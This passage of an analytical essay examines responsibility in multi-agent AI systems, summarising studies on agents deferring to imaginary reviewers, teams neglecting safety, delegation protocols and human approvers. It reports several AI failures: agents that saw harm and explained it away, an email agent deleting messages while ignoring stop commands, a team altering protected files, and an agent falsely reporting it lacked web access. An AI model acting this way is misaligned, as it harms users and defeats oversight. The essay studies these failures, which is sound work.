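Someone can check a desk with two or three agents by hand, as in the table above. For large procedures described by a logical formula, Jiang and Naumov show that no efficient method probably exists. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, and computer scientists believe both classes are harder than NP. Oddly, checking that a procedure has neither diffusion nor gaps is only Π₂-complete, so it is easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone.

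All these results depend on what the agents know. The theorem about diffusion assumes that every agent sees the earlier moves and that the agents' choices alone determine the result. Agents that work from summaries often don't see the earlier moves. Naumov and Tao give the example of a man who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have prevented the outcome by drawing the other straw, but it seems wrong to blame him for not doing so. When information is incomplete, they therefore count an agent as responsible only if it also knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this definition, elected dictatorships and gap-free procedures no longer match exactly. A policy agent without the photograph of the receipt can always stop a payment by refusing, but it can't knowingly guarantee the right decision. Making it the sole decider could therefore still leave nobody responsible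 for a wrong one.

### Agents told that others will check

None of this shows whether agents make worse decisions when they share them. Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when several people see an emergency and each leaves it to the others to help. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) looked for a similar effect in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

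In each run, the model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered among irrelevant log entries. The prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. Some prompts announced that one, two, three or five named AI models would review the answer and correct any errors. These reviewers did not exist. When there were two or more, the prompt added that they had already agreed on the wrong identifier. Shehata and Li placed the task in 100 background texts from each of three benchmarks and tried 25 line-ups of reviewers with each model, for a total of 22,500 runs. The percentages of correct answers were:

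| Model | Background text | No reviewers | One | Two, agreeing on the wrong answer | Five, agreeing on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
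| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

A single reviewer made almost no difference in eight of the nine rows. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the Multi-Challenge texts, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. It adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those runs and mostly ignored the suggestion, so it seems to have neglected the task rather than followed anyone. This result is the study's best evidence for a bystander effect.

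Accuracy fell more, and more consistently, when the model was told that the reviewers had agreed. This looks more like deference than a loss of responsibility. If each extra reviewer made the model feel less responsible, accuracy should be lower with five reviewers than with two, but it was higher in five of the six GPT and Gemini rows. The study had no condition with two reviewers who had expressed no opinion, or with one reviewer who endorsed the wrong answer, so it can't fully separate the effect of the number of reviewers from the effect of their supposed agreement.

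Sometimes the model had apparently found much of the evidence for the right answer before giving way. On the SWE-bench texts, with two reviewers, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong identifier in 74% of runs, yet its written reasoning averaged 3.4 out of 5 for citing the facts that led to the right one.

Shehata and Li defend using imaginary reviewers by arguing that a model would also read a real reviewer's opinion as text. But real reviewers give reasons and are often right, while deferring to the imaginary ones was always a mistake.

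### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one live agent with a team of nine running on the same model, which its developer had already trained to behave safely on its own. A manager agent divided the job into eight parts, one for each of eight coding agents, which shared a workspace but could not message each other. The researchers used five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

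One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them, and they were told that a missed case was fatal. The other job was to write a news recommender that kept misinformation to 5% of its top 50 articles and attracted at least five million views. Meeting both of those goals was also impossible.

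The teams usually gave less weight to safety than single agents did. On the sepsis job, the team's software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender job, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A more capable model therefore did not guarantee a safer team, and a team's result on one job did not predict its result on the other.

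To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the team did each of these less often than a single agent did, even though any of its nine agents could have done them. Some agents that noticed the harm said another agent should deal with it, explained it away, or said nothing.

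Across all five models, the single agent's sepsis software had a detection rate 24.1 points higher than the team's. When the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account statistically for 84% of it. For the recommender, they accounted for 16%, and that result was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

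The remedies are more informative, because the researchers did choose which teams received them. This table shows the average gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One coder made safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

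The safety lead had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. With Mythos Preview on sepsis, teams with a safety lead tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it about as often as a single agent did. The safety document did not lead to more testing, and the researchers think it only made the agents more cautious. Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap either.

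On the recommender, the safety lead alone made almost no difference. Teams also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score, as judged by another model, above the single agent's. Naming one responsible agent therefore helped a great deal on two kinds of work and very little on a third.

The study treats the single agent's choice as the one to aim for. That seems right, since sepsis can be fatal and the stated target was 95%. But the two goals conflicted, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less, and someone with different priorities might prefer that.

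### The wording of a duty in a six-company chain

In both studies, the team or the supposed reviewers changed several things at once. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) kept the agents' work the same but changed how the instructions described responsibility for it.

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying raw material, manufacturing, quality inspection, freight, delivery to a distributor and delivery to a shop. One agent handled each step and filed a report, in which it could raise an alarm about anything that looked wrong. In half the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. The other half were identical but had no defect. Each company's agents ran behind a separate server that controlled what they could see, and no agent saw another's report.

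The instructions described responsibility for flagging problems either as each agent's own, which it could not pass on, or as shared by all the agents. One, three or six companies ran the six steps. In control runs, the same individual or collective language applied to keeping documents instead. In all versions, every agent had the same duty to report problems. Including repeats, each of two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, received 345,600 requests.

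Before collecting the data, Arslan registered a prediction that collective wording would reduce alarms more as the number of companies grew, but that the wording about documents would not. The prediction did not come true. The estimated effect was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.1 to 1.5).

Arslan did find an unpredicted effect. Individual wording made the chain better at telling defective runs from clean ones, by 3.8 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 with Claude Haiku 4.5. With GPT-4.1 mini, the advantage was about the same with one company (3.8), three (3.6) and six (4.0). The models seem to have responded to the sentence about responsibility rather than to how many companies shared the responsibility.

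Even this effect is uncertain. For GPT-4.1 mini it came almost entirely from the most emphatic of three versions of the text, which told the agent that the duty was "yours alone". In the runs about documents, individual wording made the chain about 4.6 points worse at the same task with both models, so telling an agent that a duty is its own does not help in general. Arslan also counted an alarm from any of the six agents as an alarm for the whole chain, which can hide changes in how individual agents behave.

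### What a single decider gains and loses

The three experiments can all be right because their agents worked under different conditions. Shehata and Li's models had the whole task and all the evidence, but were also falsely told of an agreement. Arslan's agents each had an explicit duty to report problems, and telling them that they shared it changed little. In the ordinary teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, each coder had part of the job and none was assigned to test the whole. Much of what they call diffusion of responsibility may therefore be a missing assignment, as at the refund desk where nobody checks for clearance items. Assigning the job to one agent with the power to act on it often solved this problem, but assigning it to everyone did not do so reliably.

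The choice of model matters too, but no model was completely immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave way to the imaginary reviewers. Its sepsis team did almost as well as the model did alone, but its recommender team was 14 points less safe.

These results support giving one agent both the duty to check the finished result and the authority to change it. They don't show that one agent should make the decision alone, which Naumov and Tao's theorems would require. The safety lead worked in a team whose other members could still edit files, and none of the experiments compared having a sole decider with giving an agent a veto.

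A sole decider usually approves more bad claims than two agents who can each veto. Suppose the policy agent and the fraud agent each miss 10% of bad claims, independently of each other. The shop then pays 1% of bad claims with the veto and 10% with a sole decider. But if each agent also wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, the shop turns away nearly 10% of honest customers with the veto, compared with 5% with a sole decider. The veto's advantage on bad claims shrinks if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if they always do.

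For small refunds, the shop could have the fraud agent write down its finding without voting, and let the policy agent decide. The policy agent should record its own reading of the receipt before it sees that finding, since GPT-5.4 often abandoned a correct answer after hearing that others disagreed. The policy agent would be responsible for the decision, and the fraud agent for the accuracy of its finding. The shop would still lose the money if the policy agent ignored a correct warning.

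For large refunds, the second agent's veto is probably worth having, even though it spreads responsibility. Jiang and Naumov warn that having several responsible agents leads to a "circle of blame", in which each points to the others. That is a nuisance after a loss, but the shop can reduce it by agreeing in advance on each agent's share of responsibility. The second agent may also prevent the loss altogether by stopping a bad payment.

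## What a supervising agent remains responsible for

The orchestrating agent at the supervised refund desk never reads a receipt or sends money, but it can cause a bad refund by leaving a check out of its plan, choosing an unsuitable agent, giving vague instructions or accepting poor work. How responsible it is for the result depends first on whether it keeps control of the claim after another agent starts work.

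### Calling an agent or handing over to it

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a current guide for developers, describes two ways to bring in a specialist. A manager agent can call the specialist as a tool for a limited task, such as writing a summary. The specialist returns the result to the manager, which writes the final answer. Alternatively, the manager can hand off the conversation, and the specialist answers the customer directly. In OpenAI's sample code for a handoff, a triage agent passes customers to a billing agent or a refund agent. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes the same choice. One Docker tool delegates a subtask and collects the result, while another lets the receiving agent continue the conversation with the user.

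Suppose the customer asks whether the shop will refund the coat. If the orchestrator calls the policy agent as a tool, the policy agent is responsible for its finding and the orchestrator is responsible for the reply. If the finding arrives without the dates it relies on, the orchestrator should ask for them before promising $240. After a handoff, the policy agent is responsible for both the finding and the reply. The orchestrator is still responsible for picking the right agent and passing on the photograph, but it would be unfair to blame it for a promise made in a conversation it could no longer see.

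A handoff can also leave no agent watching the whole case. Suppose the refund agent refunds the coat, and the customer then disputes the original charge with the billing agent. If neither specialist can see the other's work, the shop may pay twice, even though each agent handled its part correctly. A manager that had called both as tools could have noticed the duplicate. A developer who chooses handoffs is responsible for adding another check, such as a shared record of payments.

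Delegating a task leaves open which permissions go with it. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) proposes a way of programming in which a specialist agent keeps its own declared permissions when another agent calls it. The chain of calls shows which agent each action belongs to. For example, an orchestrator could ask a payment agent to send money without gaining the power to send it itself. The paper's safety proofs assume that the software intercepts every action and checks it correctly.

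### From the first plan to the last resort

A supervising agent that keeps control has to divide the task, choose workers, state what counts as done, monitor progress, combine the results and stop the work when necessary. Supervisor and worker can each fail at every step:

| Step | Supervisor's failure | Worker's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the task | assigns nobody to check for clearance items | does only half of its assigned part |
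| Choosing workers | sends a photograph to an agent listed as text-only | claims it can read photographs when it can't |
| Stating what counts as done | asks for a decision but no comparison of dates | reports a comparison it never made |
| Monitoring | doesn't notice that the receipt reader has stopped | finds the month illegible and doesn't report it |
| Combining results | ignores two reports with different dates | submits the wrong date |
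| Stopping or escalating | orders the payment despite a fraud warning | pays after an order to stop |

Current models sometimes fail at the first step by not delegating at all. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private documents and tools worked for different people or organisations. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lead agents often contacted none of the others, even when they had a full directory. Whether they made contact depended mainly on whether the task description named the agent that held a missing document. In one antitrust case, the lead listed an expert report as "not provided" although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report. That agent was not at fault, since nobody had asked it for anything.

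When lead agents did delegate, they sometimes changed the limits on the work, for example by dropping a price ceiling or a required approval. Suppose a lead agent's instructions leave out the shop's rule that payments over $500 need approval. A payment agent that then sends $550 without approval has followed its instructions, so the lead agent is at fault. If the payment agent's own standing instructions contain the rule, both are at fault.

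Choosing a worker is harder when agents misjudge their own abilities. In a study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, one agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Such false reports can spread through a team and stop anyone from trying again. The worker is responsible for the false report, but the supervisor shares the fault if it had reason to doubt the report, for example because the worker had fetched a page earlier.

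*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends delegating a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the supervisor should divide the task further. A decision about whether a shop owes a refund is hard to check, for example, but the supervisor can divide it into copying a date, counting the days and comparing the total with 30, which are all easy to check. Some questions, such as whether a customer has worn a coat, remain matters of judgment however finely the supervisor divides them, and the supervisor would then need a second opinion or a human.

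Monitoring and combining results went wrong in several ways in the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined. Lead agents often filed their final report before the others had replied, especially in larger teams. Some kept asking for material after hearing that it was unavailable. The messaging software is partly at fault because it gives a lead agent no way to tell a slow reply from a deadlock. But no agent in any run refetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. A supervisor that skips these checks may pass on every factual mistake in the results, even if it combines them neatly.

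Checking becomes harder when workers delegate too. If the policy agent passes the date check to another agent, the orchestrator may have no access to that agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it delegated to and send a signed report to the agent above it. The orchestrator would then judge how well the policy agent supervises the date checker. This is more practical than having the orchestrator inspect everything, but the work can still be wrong, because a signature only proves who vouched for it.

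How a supervisor should respond to a problem depends on whether it can undo the consequences. Tomašev and colleagues would let the supervisor reassign reversible work automatically, but require it to stop or consult a human when a critical action can't be reversed. The shop can reread a receipt at almost no cost but may be unable to recover $240 from a customer, so the orchestrator should resolve any doubt about the date before it calls the payment agent.

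*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many failures arise in specification and coordination. The researchers collected 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. In the current version of the paper, system design accounts for 44.2% of the failures, poor coordination between agents for 32.3% and inadequate checking for 23.5%.

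The first two groups make up 76.5%, but supervisors are not to blame for all of that. The design group, which an earlier version called "specification issues", includes workers that disobeyed their instructions, and the coordination group includes workers that withheld information. Human experts agreed closely with one another when they labelled a sample, but a language model labelled the full set. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Shekkizhar and colleagues found some of the same problems in much newer models, but in scenarios designed to diagnose failures, so their results can't be used to update the percentages.

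### Duties before and after the worker agrees

A supervisor and a worker can both neglect a task if each thinks the other is handling it. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a commitment record for every delegation. The teams in the paper have no central orchestrator. Any agent can delegate part of its work and then supervises that part.

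The record includes the delegator, the worker and the requested outcome. It also covers when the work may start, the evidence that will show it is complete, and the worker's scope, permissions, budget and deadline. The delegator must manage the delegation from the moment it sends the request, but the worker has no duty to deliver until it accepts.

At the refund desk, the orchestrator might ask the policy agent to decide the coat claim, starting when the photograph of the receipt arrives. The record would go through these stages:

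| Status | What has happened | Who has a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The orchestrator has sent the request | orchestrator only |
| Agreed | The policy agent has accepted | both, though the work may not start yet |
| Detached | The photograph has arrived, so the start condition is met | both, and the decision is now owed |
| Executing | The policy agent has reported that it has started | both |
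| Discharged | The orchestrator has checked the evidence and found it sufficient | neither |

A record can end in four other ways. The orchestrator marks it as *violated* if it verifies that the policy agent missed the outcome or broke an agreed limit, and *cancelled* if it calls off the work early. It can also mark the record as *released*, which excuses the policy agent without recording a fault. A record becomes *expired* if the deadline passes before the matter is resolved.

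These stages make it easier to tell who is at fault in some cases. If the policy agent never answers the request and the claim sits for a week, the orchestrator is responsible, because it should have asked another agent. If the policy agent accepts and then does nothing, both are at fault, the policy agent for not delivering and the orchestrator for not noticing. A change to the task takes effect only when both agree to a new version, so the orchestrator can't add a fraud check to the instructions afterwards and blame the policy agent for omitting it. If the policy agent delegates the date check, it is still responsible to the orchestrator for a correct decision.

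A worker's acceptance of a task is useful evidence that it received the task and its terms, but weak evidence that it can do the task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents may be reluctant to refuse even a bad request, because developers train them to follow instructions. The delegator also decides whether the worker has succeeded, so it may be judging a dispute in which it is itself at fault. An organization that used these records to assign blame would need someone else to review contested ones.

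Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on teams of 16 agents and compared it with ten other coordination methods. In the most relevant tests, they split the available tools at random among the agents so that none could finish alone. On Claw-Eval, a set of tasks that use several software services and include deliberate failures, the method scored 72.8 with GPT-5.4, compared with 66.5 for the best alternative. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, it scored 63.0 against 44.3. It had no such advantage with GPT-5.4 on mathematics and programming problems that an agent could solve alone, where it tied for first on one set and came second on the other.

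The researchers then removed parts of the method, using GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval:

| Version | Task score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 |
| Delegator has no explicit duty | 60.4 |
| Worker has no explicit duty | 50.4 |
| No tracking of each commitment's status | 56.6 |
| No standard messages for proposing, reporting and checking work | 46.7 |

Removing either duty did damage, but removing the worker's did more than removing the delegator's. Teams with commitment records also handled failed tool calls better. GPTSwarm, one of the alternatives, reacted to 95.0% of these failures, but only 32.5% of its reactions solved or avoided the problem. With the records, teams reacted to 99.0% of failures, and 67.0% of their reactions worked. A third of their reactions still failed, so giving an agent the duty to intervene does not ensure that it can intervene successfully.

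The full method gave the original task to all 16 agents, who then made individual commitments to one another. When the researchers gave it first to the one agent that seemed most suitable, the score fell to 61.5. The records make each delegated part easier to assign, but a shop that wants one agent in charge of every claim might perform worse.

### Doing the work and accepting it

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) keeps a conventional hierarchy and assigns two roles for each piece of work. The *responsible agent* produces the result and corrects it. The *supervising agent* remains answerable for the larger goal that the result serves. It normally reviews the result itself, but it can appoint a specialist reviewer. Even then, it has to combine the accepted results and check them against the original requirements.

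A result is accepted only if it meets the written criteria and the reviewer approves it. Work that depends on the result cannot start until then. AutoSwarm also distinguishes finishing a task from succeeding at it. If the policy agent gives up on the coat claim, its part is closed, but the payment agent must still wait because it has no accepted decision to act on.

Suppose the orchestrator appoints a specialist to review receipt readings, and the specialist approves "12 May" after looking at the photograph. The intake agent is responsible for the misreading and the specialist for the bad review. Supervising them does not by itself put the orchestrator at fault, but it would be at fault if it also had an order record dated 12 March, because it was still responsible for combining the results.

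Similarly, when a required reply doesn't arrive in time, AutoSwarm alerts the supervising agent and gives it the unanswered question. The supervisor can ask for clarification, assign a replacement or remove a requirement that no longer applies, but AutoSwarm never treats a missing reply as approval. This avoids the early filing that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed, as long as whoever configures the system marks the reply as required.

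The main comparison used 117 crafting puzzles from a Minecraft simulator, all attempted with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each arrangement had one run:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 87 |
| AutoSwarm without written acceptance criteria | 82 |
| AutoSwarm without supervisory review | 72 |
| Several agents that don't communicate | 82 |
| One agent | 71 |
| One agent with built-in subagents | 69 |
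| One coordinator and three workers | 57 |

Adding a coordinator did not by itself improve results. The team with one coordinator and three workers solved 14 fewer problems than a single agent and 25 fewer than agents that never exchanged messages. AutoSwarm's supervised team did much better, but it solved 15 fewer problems when supervisors stopped reviewing work before using it, which removed most of its advantage. With only one run each, the five-problem difference between AutoSwarm and the agents that didn't communicate could be chance. The loss from removing review is more convincing, but the task was a game with definite right answers, which makes reviewing easier than it is in most office work.

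On 20 long programming tasks, each attempted twice, AutoSwarm raised the pass rate of three models by 10 to 15 percentage points over a single agent, or four to six more successes in 40 attempts. On 80 investment banking tasks, it met every requirement in 41.25% of cases, compared with a published score of 35.30% for the same model working alone. Li and colleagues did not rerun the single model, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap.

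In one run they describe, a worker building an interpreter for the programming language Scheme made the same mistake that a single agent had made. The worker's tests exposed the mistake, the worker fixed it, and the supervising agent independently confirmed the fix. But with MiniMax-M3, one of the three models, the team altered protected files more often than a single agent did. A supervisor that approves such a change shares responsibility for it if the list of protected files was among its criteria.

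### Liability firebreaks in long chains

When a chain of agents crosses several companies, the shop may not know which agents worked on a claim. For example, its orchestrator might call a vendor's policy agent, which calls another company's receipt reader, which calls a third company's image service. Tomašev and colleagues think each party should answer for all the work it accepted, including any part it passed on. If the image service caused a loss, the shop would seek compensation from the vendor, which could then seek it from the company it hired, and so on down the chain.

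This depends on every link having a suitable contract. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a *liability firebreak*, a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream or stop and ask the human at the start of the chain for renewed authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against the other agents' failures. At the refund desk, the vendor's agent could either guarantee the result, whatever the receipt reader and image service do, or ask the shop before using them.

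Under delegation-degree weights, an agent's share of responsibility shrinks as it passes on more authority. An agent that accepts liability at a firebreak, however, remains liable for the whole downstream loss, so its operator gains nothing by adding subcontractors.

One objection is that software cannot accept liability. The vendor's agent owns nothing and no court can make it pay, so its promise to cover a loss is only text. Tomašev and colleagues partly answer this by having the agent put money into escrow before it starts work. A third party or an automated contract holds the money until someone has checked the result. But the agent has nothing to deposit unless a company has supplied the money and agreed to risk losing it.

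The proposal makes sense only if an organisation backs the agent. "The agent assumes liability" must then mean that the vendor has authorised its agent to commit it to paying, on terms the shop can enforce. The vendor must also be able to pay. A $500 deposit covers the $240 coat, but if the same fault causes 100 identical refunds, the shop loses $24,000. The contract therefore needs a limit on total claims as well as on each claim, and the vendor may need insurance to cover claims up to the total limit.

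The organisation should also decide in advance when its agent may accept liability and when it must ask permission. An agent with no money at stake might accept liability every time to finish the task, or ask permission every time to protect its operator. A vendor might authorise its agent to guarantee refunds up to $500 when it uses two named subcontractors, and require it to stop and request renewed authority in all other cases. The request should identify the new subcontractor and the risk, since a shop employee who sees only "Continue?" cannot make an informed decision. Approval of the subcontractor should not excuse the vendor for its own mistakes, such as ignoring a mismatch between two dates.

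Tomašev and colleagues propose the firebreak but have not tested it. It is most useful where work passes from one company to another. If the shop runs every agent itself, an agent that "accepts liability" only moves the loss from one part of the shop to another, so only the instruction to stop protects the shop.

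## When a human supervisor can fairly be held responsible

An agent that asks for permission needs a person who can give a sensible answer. At the refund desk, that person is the employee who approves payments above $500. The employee is recorded as the approver of every bad refund above that amount, but may have had no way to prevent it.

### What an approver needs

Under Thompson's requirement that a person act knowingly and freely, someone who supervises software can fairly be held responsible only if they have the authority to change or stop the work, the information that would reveal a mistake, and enough time and competence to judge it. They also need a real alternative to approving the work, so that they can refuse without losing their job.

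Suppose the intake agent misreads the month on a receipt for a $640 coat. The approver sees a summary: bought 12 May, returned 20 May, within policy. The photograph of the receipt stays with the intake agent. The approver handles 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, an average of 72 seconds each if they take no breaks.

| Condition | Situation at the desk | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The approver can refuse any payment | yes |
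| Information | The summary has the wrong date and no photograph | no |
| Time | 72 seconds, when finding the original order takes several minutes | no |
| Competence | Any employee can compare two dates | yes |
| Real alternative | The manager counts refusals as unfinished work | doubtful |

The refund would not have happened without this approver, but it would be unfair to blame them for missing the date. The fault lies with whoever designed the summary and set the workload. If the shop attached the photograph, stopped penalising refusals and cut the load to 40 requests a day, which would allow 12 minutes for each, a missed date would usually be the approver's fault.

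Many real jobs probably fall between these two. An approver might have a link to the photograph but no time to open it 400 times a day. They can't do the check, but they can tell the manager so. If the manager is told and changes nothing, most of the responsibility moves to the manager. An approver who says nothing for a year and keeps approving unread claims shares the responsibility.

A supervisor's authority to stop an agent also has to work in practice. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a researcher at Meta let an agent sort her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. Although she had every right to stop it, the agent carried on after she sent several stop commands from her phone, until she shut down the process by hand.

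Authority and knowledge can also be held by different parties. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites the term "responsibility vacuum" for a decision over which nobody has both the authority and the capacity to judge. At the refund desk, the approver has the authority but not the photograph, which is with the intake agent.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person who had only limited control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

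One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A jammed valve let cooling water drain away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators relied on a reading that wrongly suggested there was plenty, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that set off the accident but kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's management, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

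The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the stall warning started again. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of this type, but this aircraft still had the old ones. French investigators listed the sensors, the confusing feedback and the crew's training among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

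Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects that public accounts focused on them and left out the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do. A refund approver is in a similar position. The approval is the last human act on the claim and is recorded with a name and time, while the decision to leave the photograph out of the summary may not appear in the claim's history.

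A contract can put a user in much the same position. Farrag and Saber compared coding agents' terms of service with their documentation. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes a feature that does the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval.

Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer, not the technicians. Those accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish thinks misplaced blame is most likely just after a highly publicised accident, so a shop has good reason to find out what its approver could see before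 it holds anyone responsible.

### The case for holding the approver responsible

American aviation law is stricter. Under a federal rule that Elish quotes, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. She reports that courts have consistently upheld the rule.

There are good arguments for such a rule. Someone who accepts a paid job as an approver, with the power to refuse claims, also agrees to answer for how they use that power. If they can lose something by approving a bad claim, they have a reason to look closely. An approver who never read the summary can also claim that it was misleading, and an outsider may be unable to tell them from one who was actually misled. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be.

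A supervisor can fairly be held responsible only if they have real power over the work. The aviation rule gives the pilot final authority along with responsibility. An approver who can't see the receipt or slow down the queue has accepted the title but lacks the power that would justify blaming them. Their consent also counts for less if nobody told them, when they took the job, how little they would see.

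The two views can agree on a narrower duty. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision they are actually able to make, and the executive who approved the agent's role is responsible for the design of that role.

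At the shop, the approver would then be responsible for reading the summary, questioning obvious contradictions and reporting that the job can't be done properly. The manager would be responsible for the contents of the summary and the number of requests. The shop could still ask the approver to explain any approval, but "The date on the form was 12 May and I had no photograph" would be enough.

People still disagree about responsibility when a person has the information but has lost the skill to use it. Elish writes that the Air France pilots knew enough to recover, but that the system had in many ways left them unable to act on what they knew. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and flying skills fade without practice. A defender of the strict rule would reply that recovering from a stall is a basic part of the job. Both points seem right,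 which supports holding the pilots responsible for their flying and the airline responsible for their training.

### How often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

It would be easier to blame people who approve an agent's work if careful people nearly always caught its mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had an error that the checks missed. Participants could read, test and edit the code, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

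Participants readily noticed the errors that made the checks fail. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the error, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a shop shouldn't assume that an employee who uses agents every day is good at checking them.

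Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped them fix more errors, because the repairs themselves took time. Still, someone who has 72 seconds for each decision has little chance to become suspicious and investigate.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after a visible one, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed a lot in difficulty, so the evidence is weak at best.

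These people had the authority to change the code and all the information they needed, but they missed most of the silent errors. A missed error is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. A fairer test is whether a careful person with the same evidence would have caught it. If most careful people would have missed it too, replacing the approver is unlikely to help, and the shop needs a different check.

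The agent's job title may matter as well. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which 1,261 managers and executives had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The researchers attributed the same documents to an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. They counted 813 responses as reliable.

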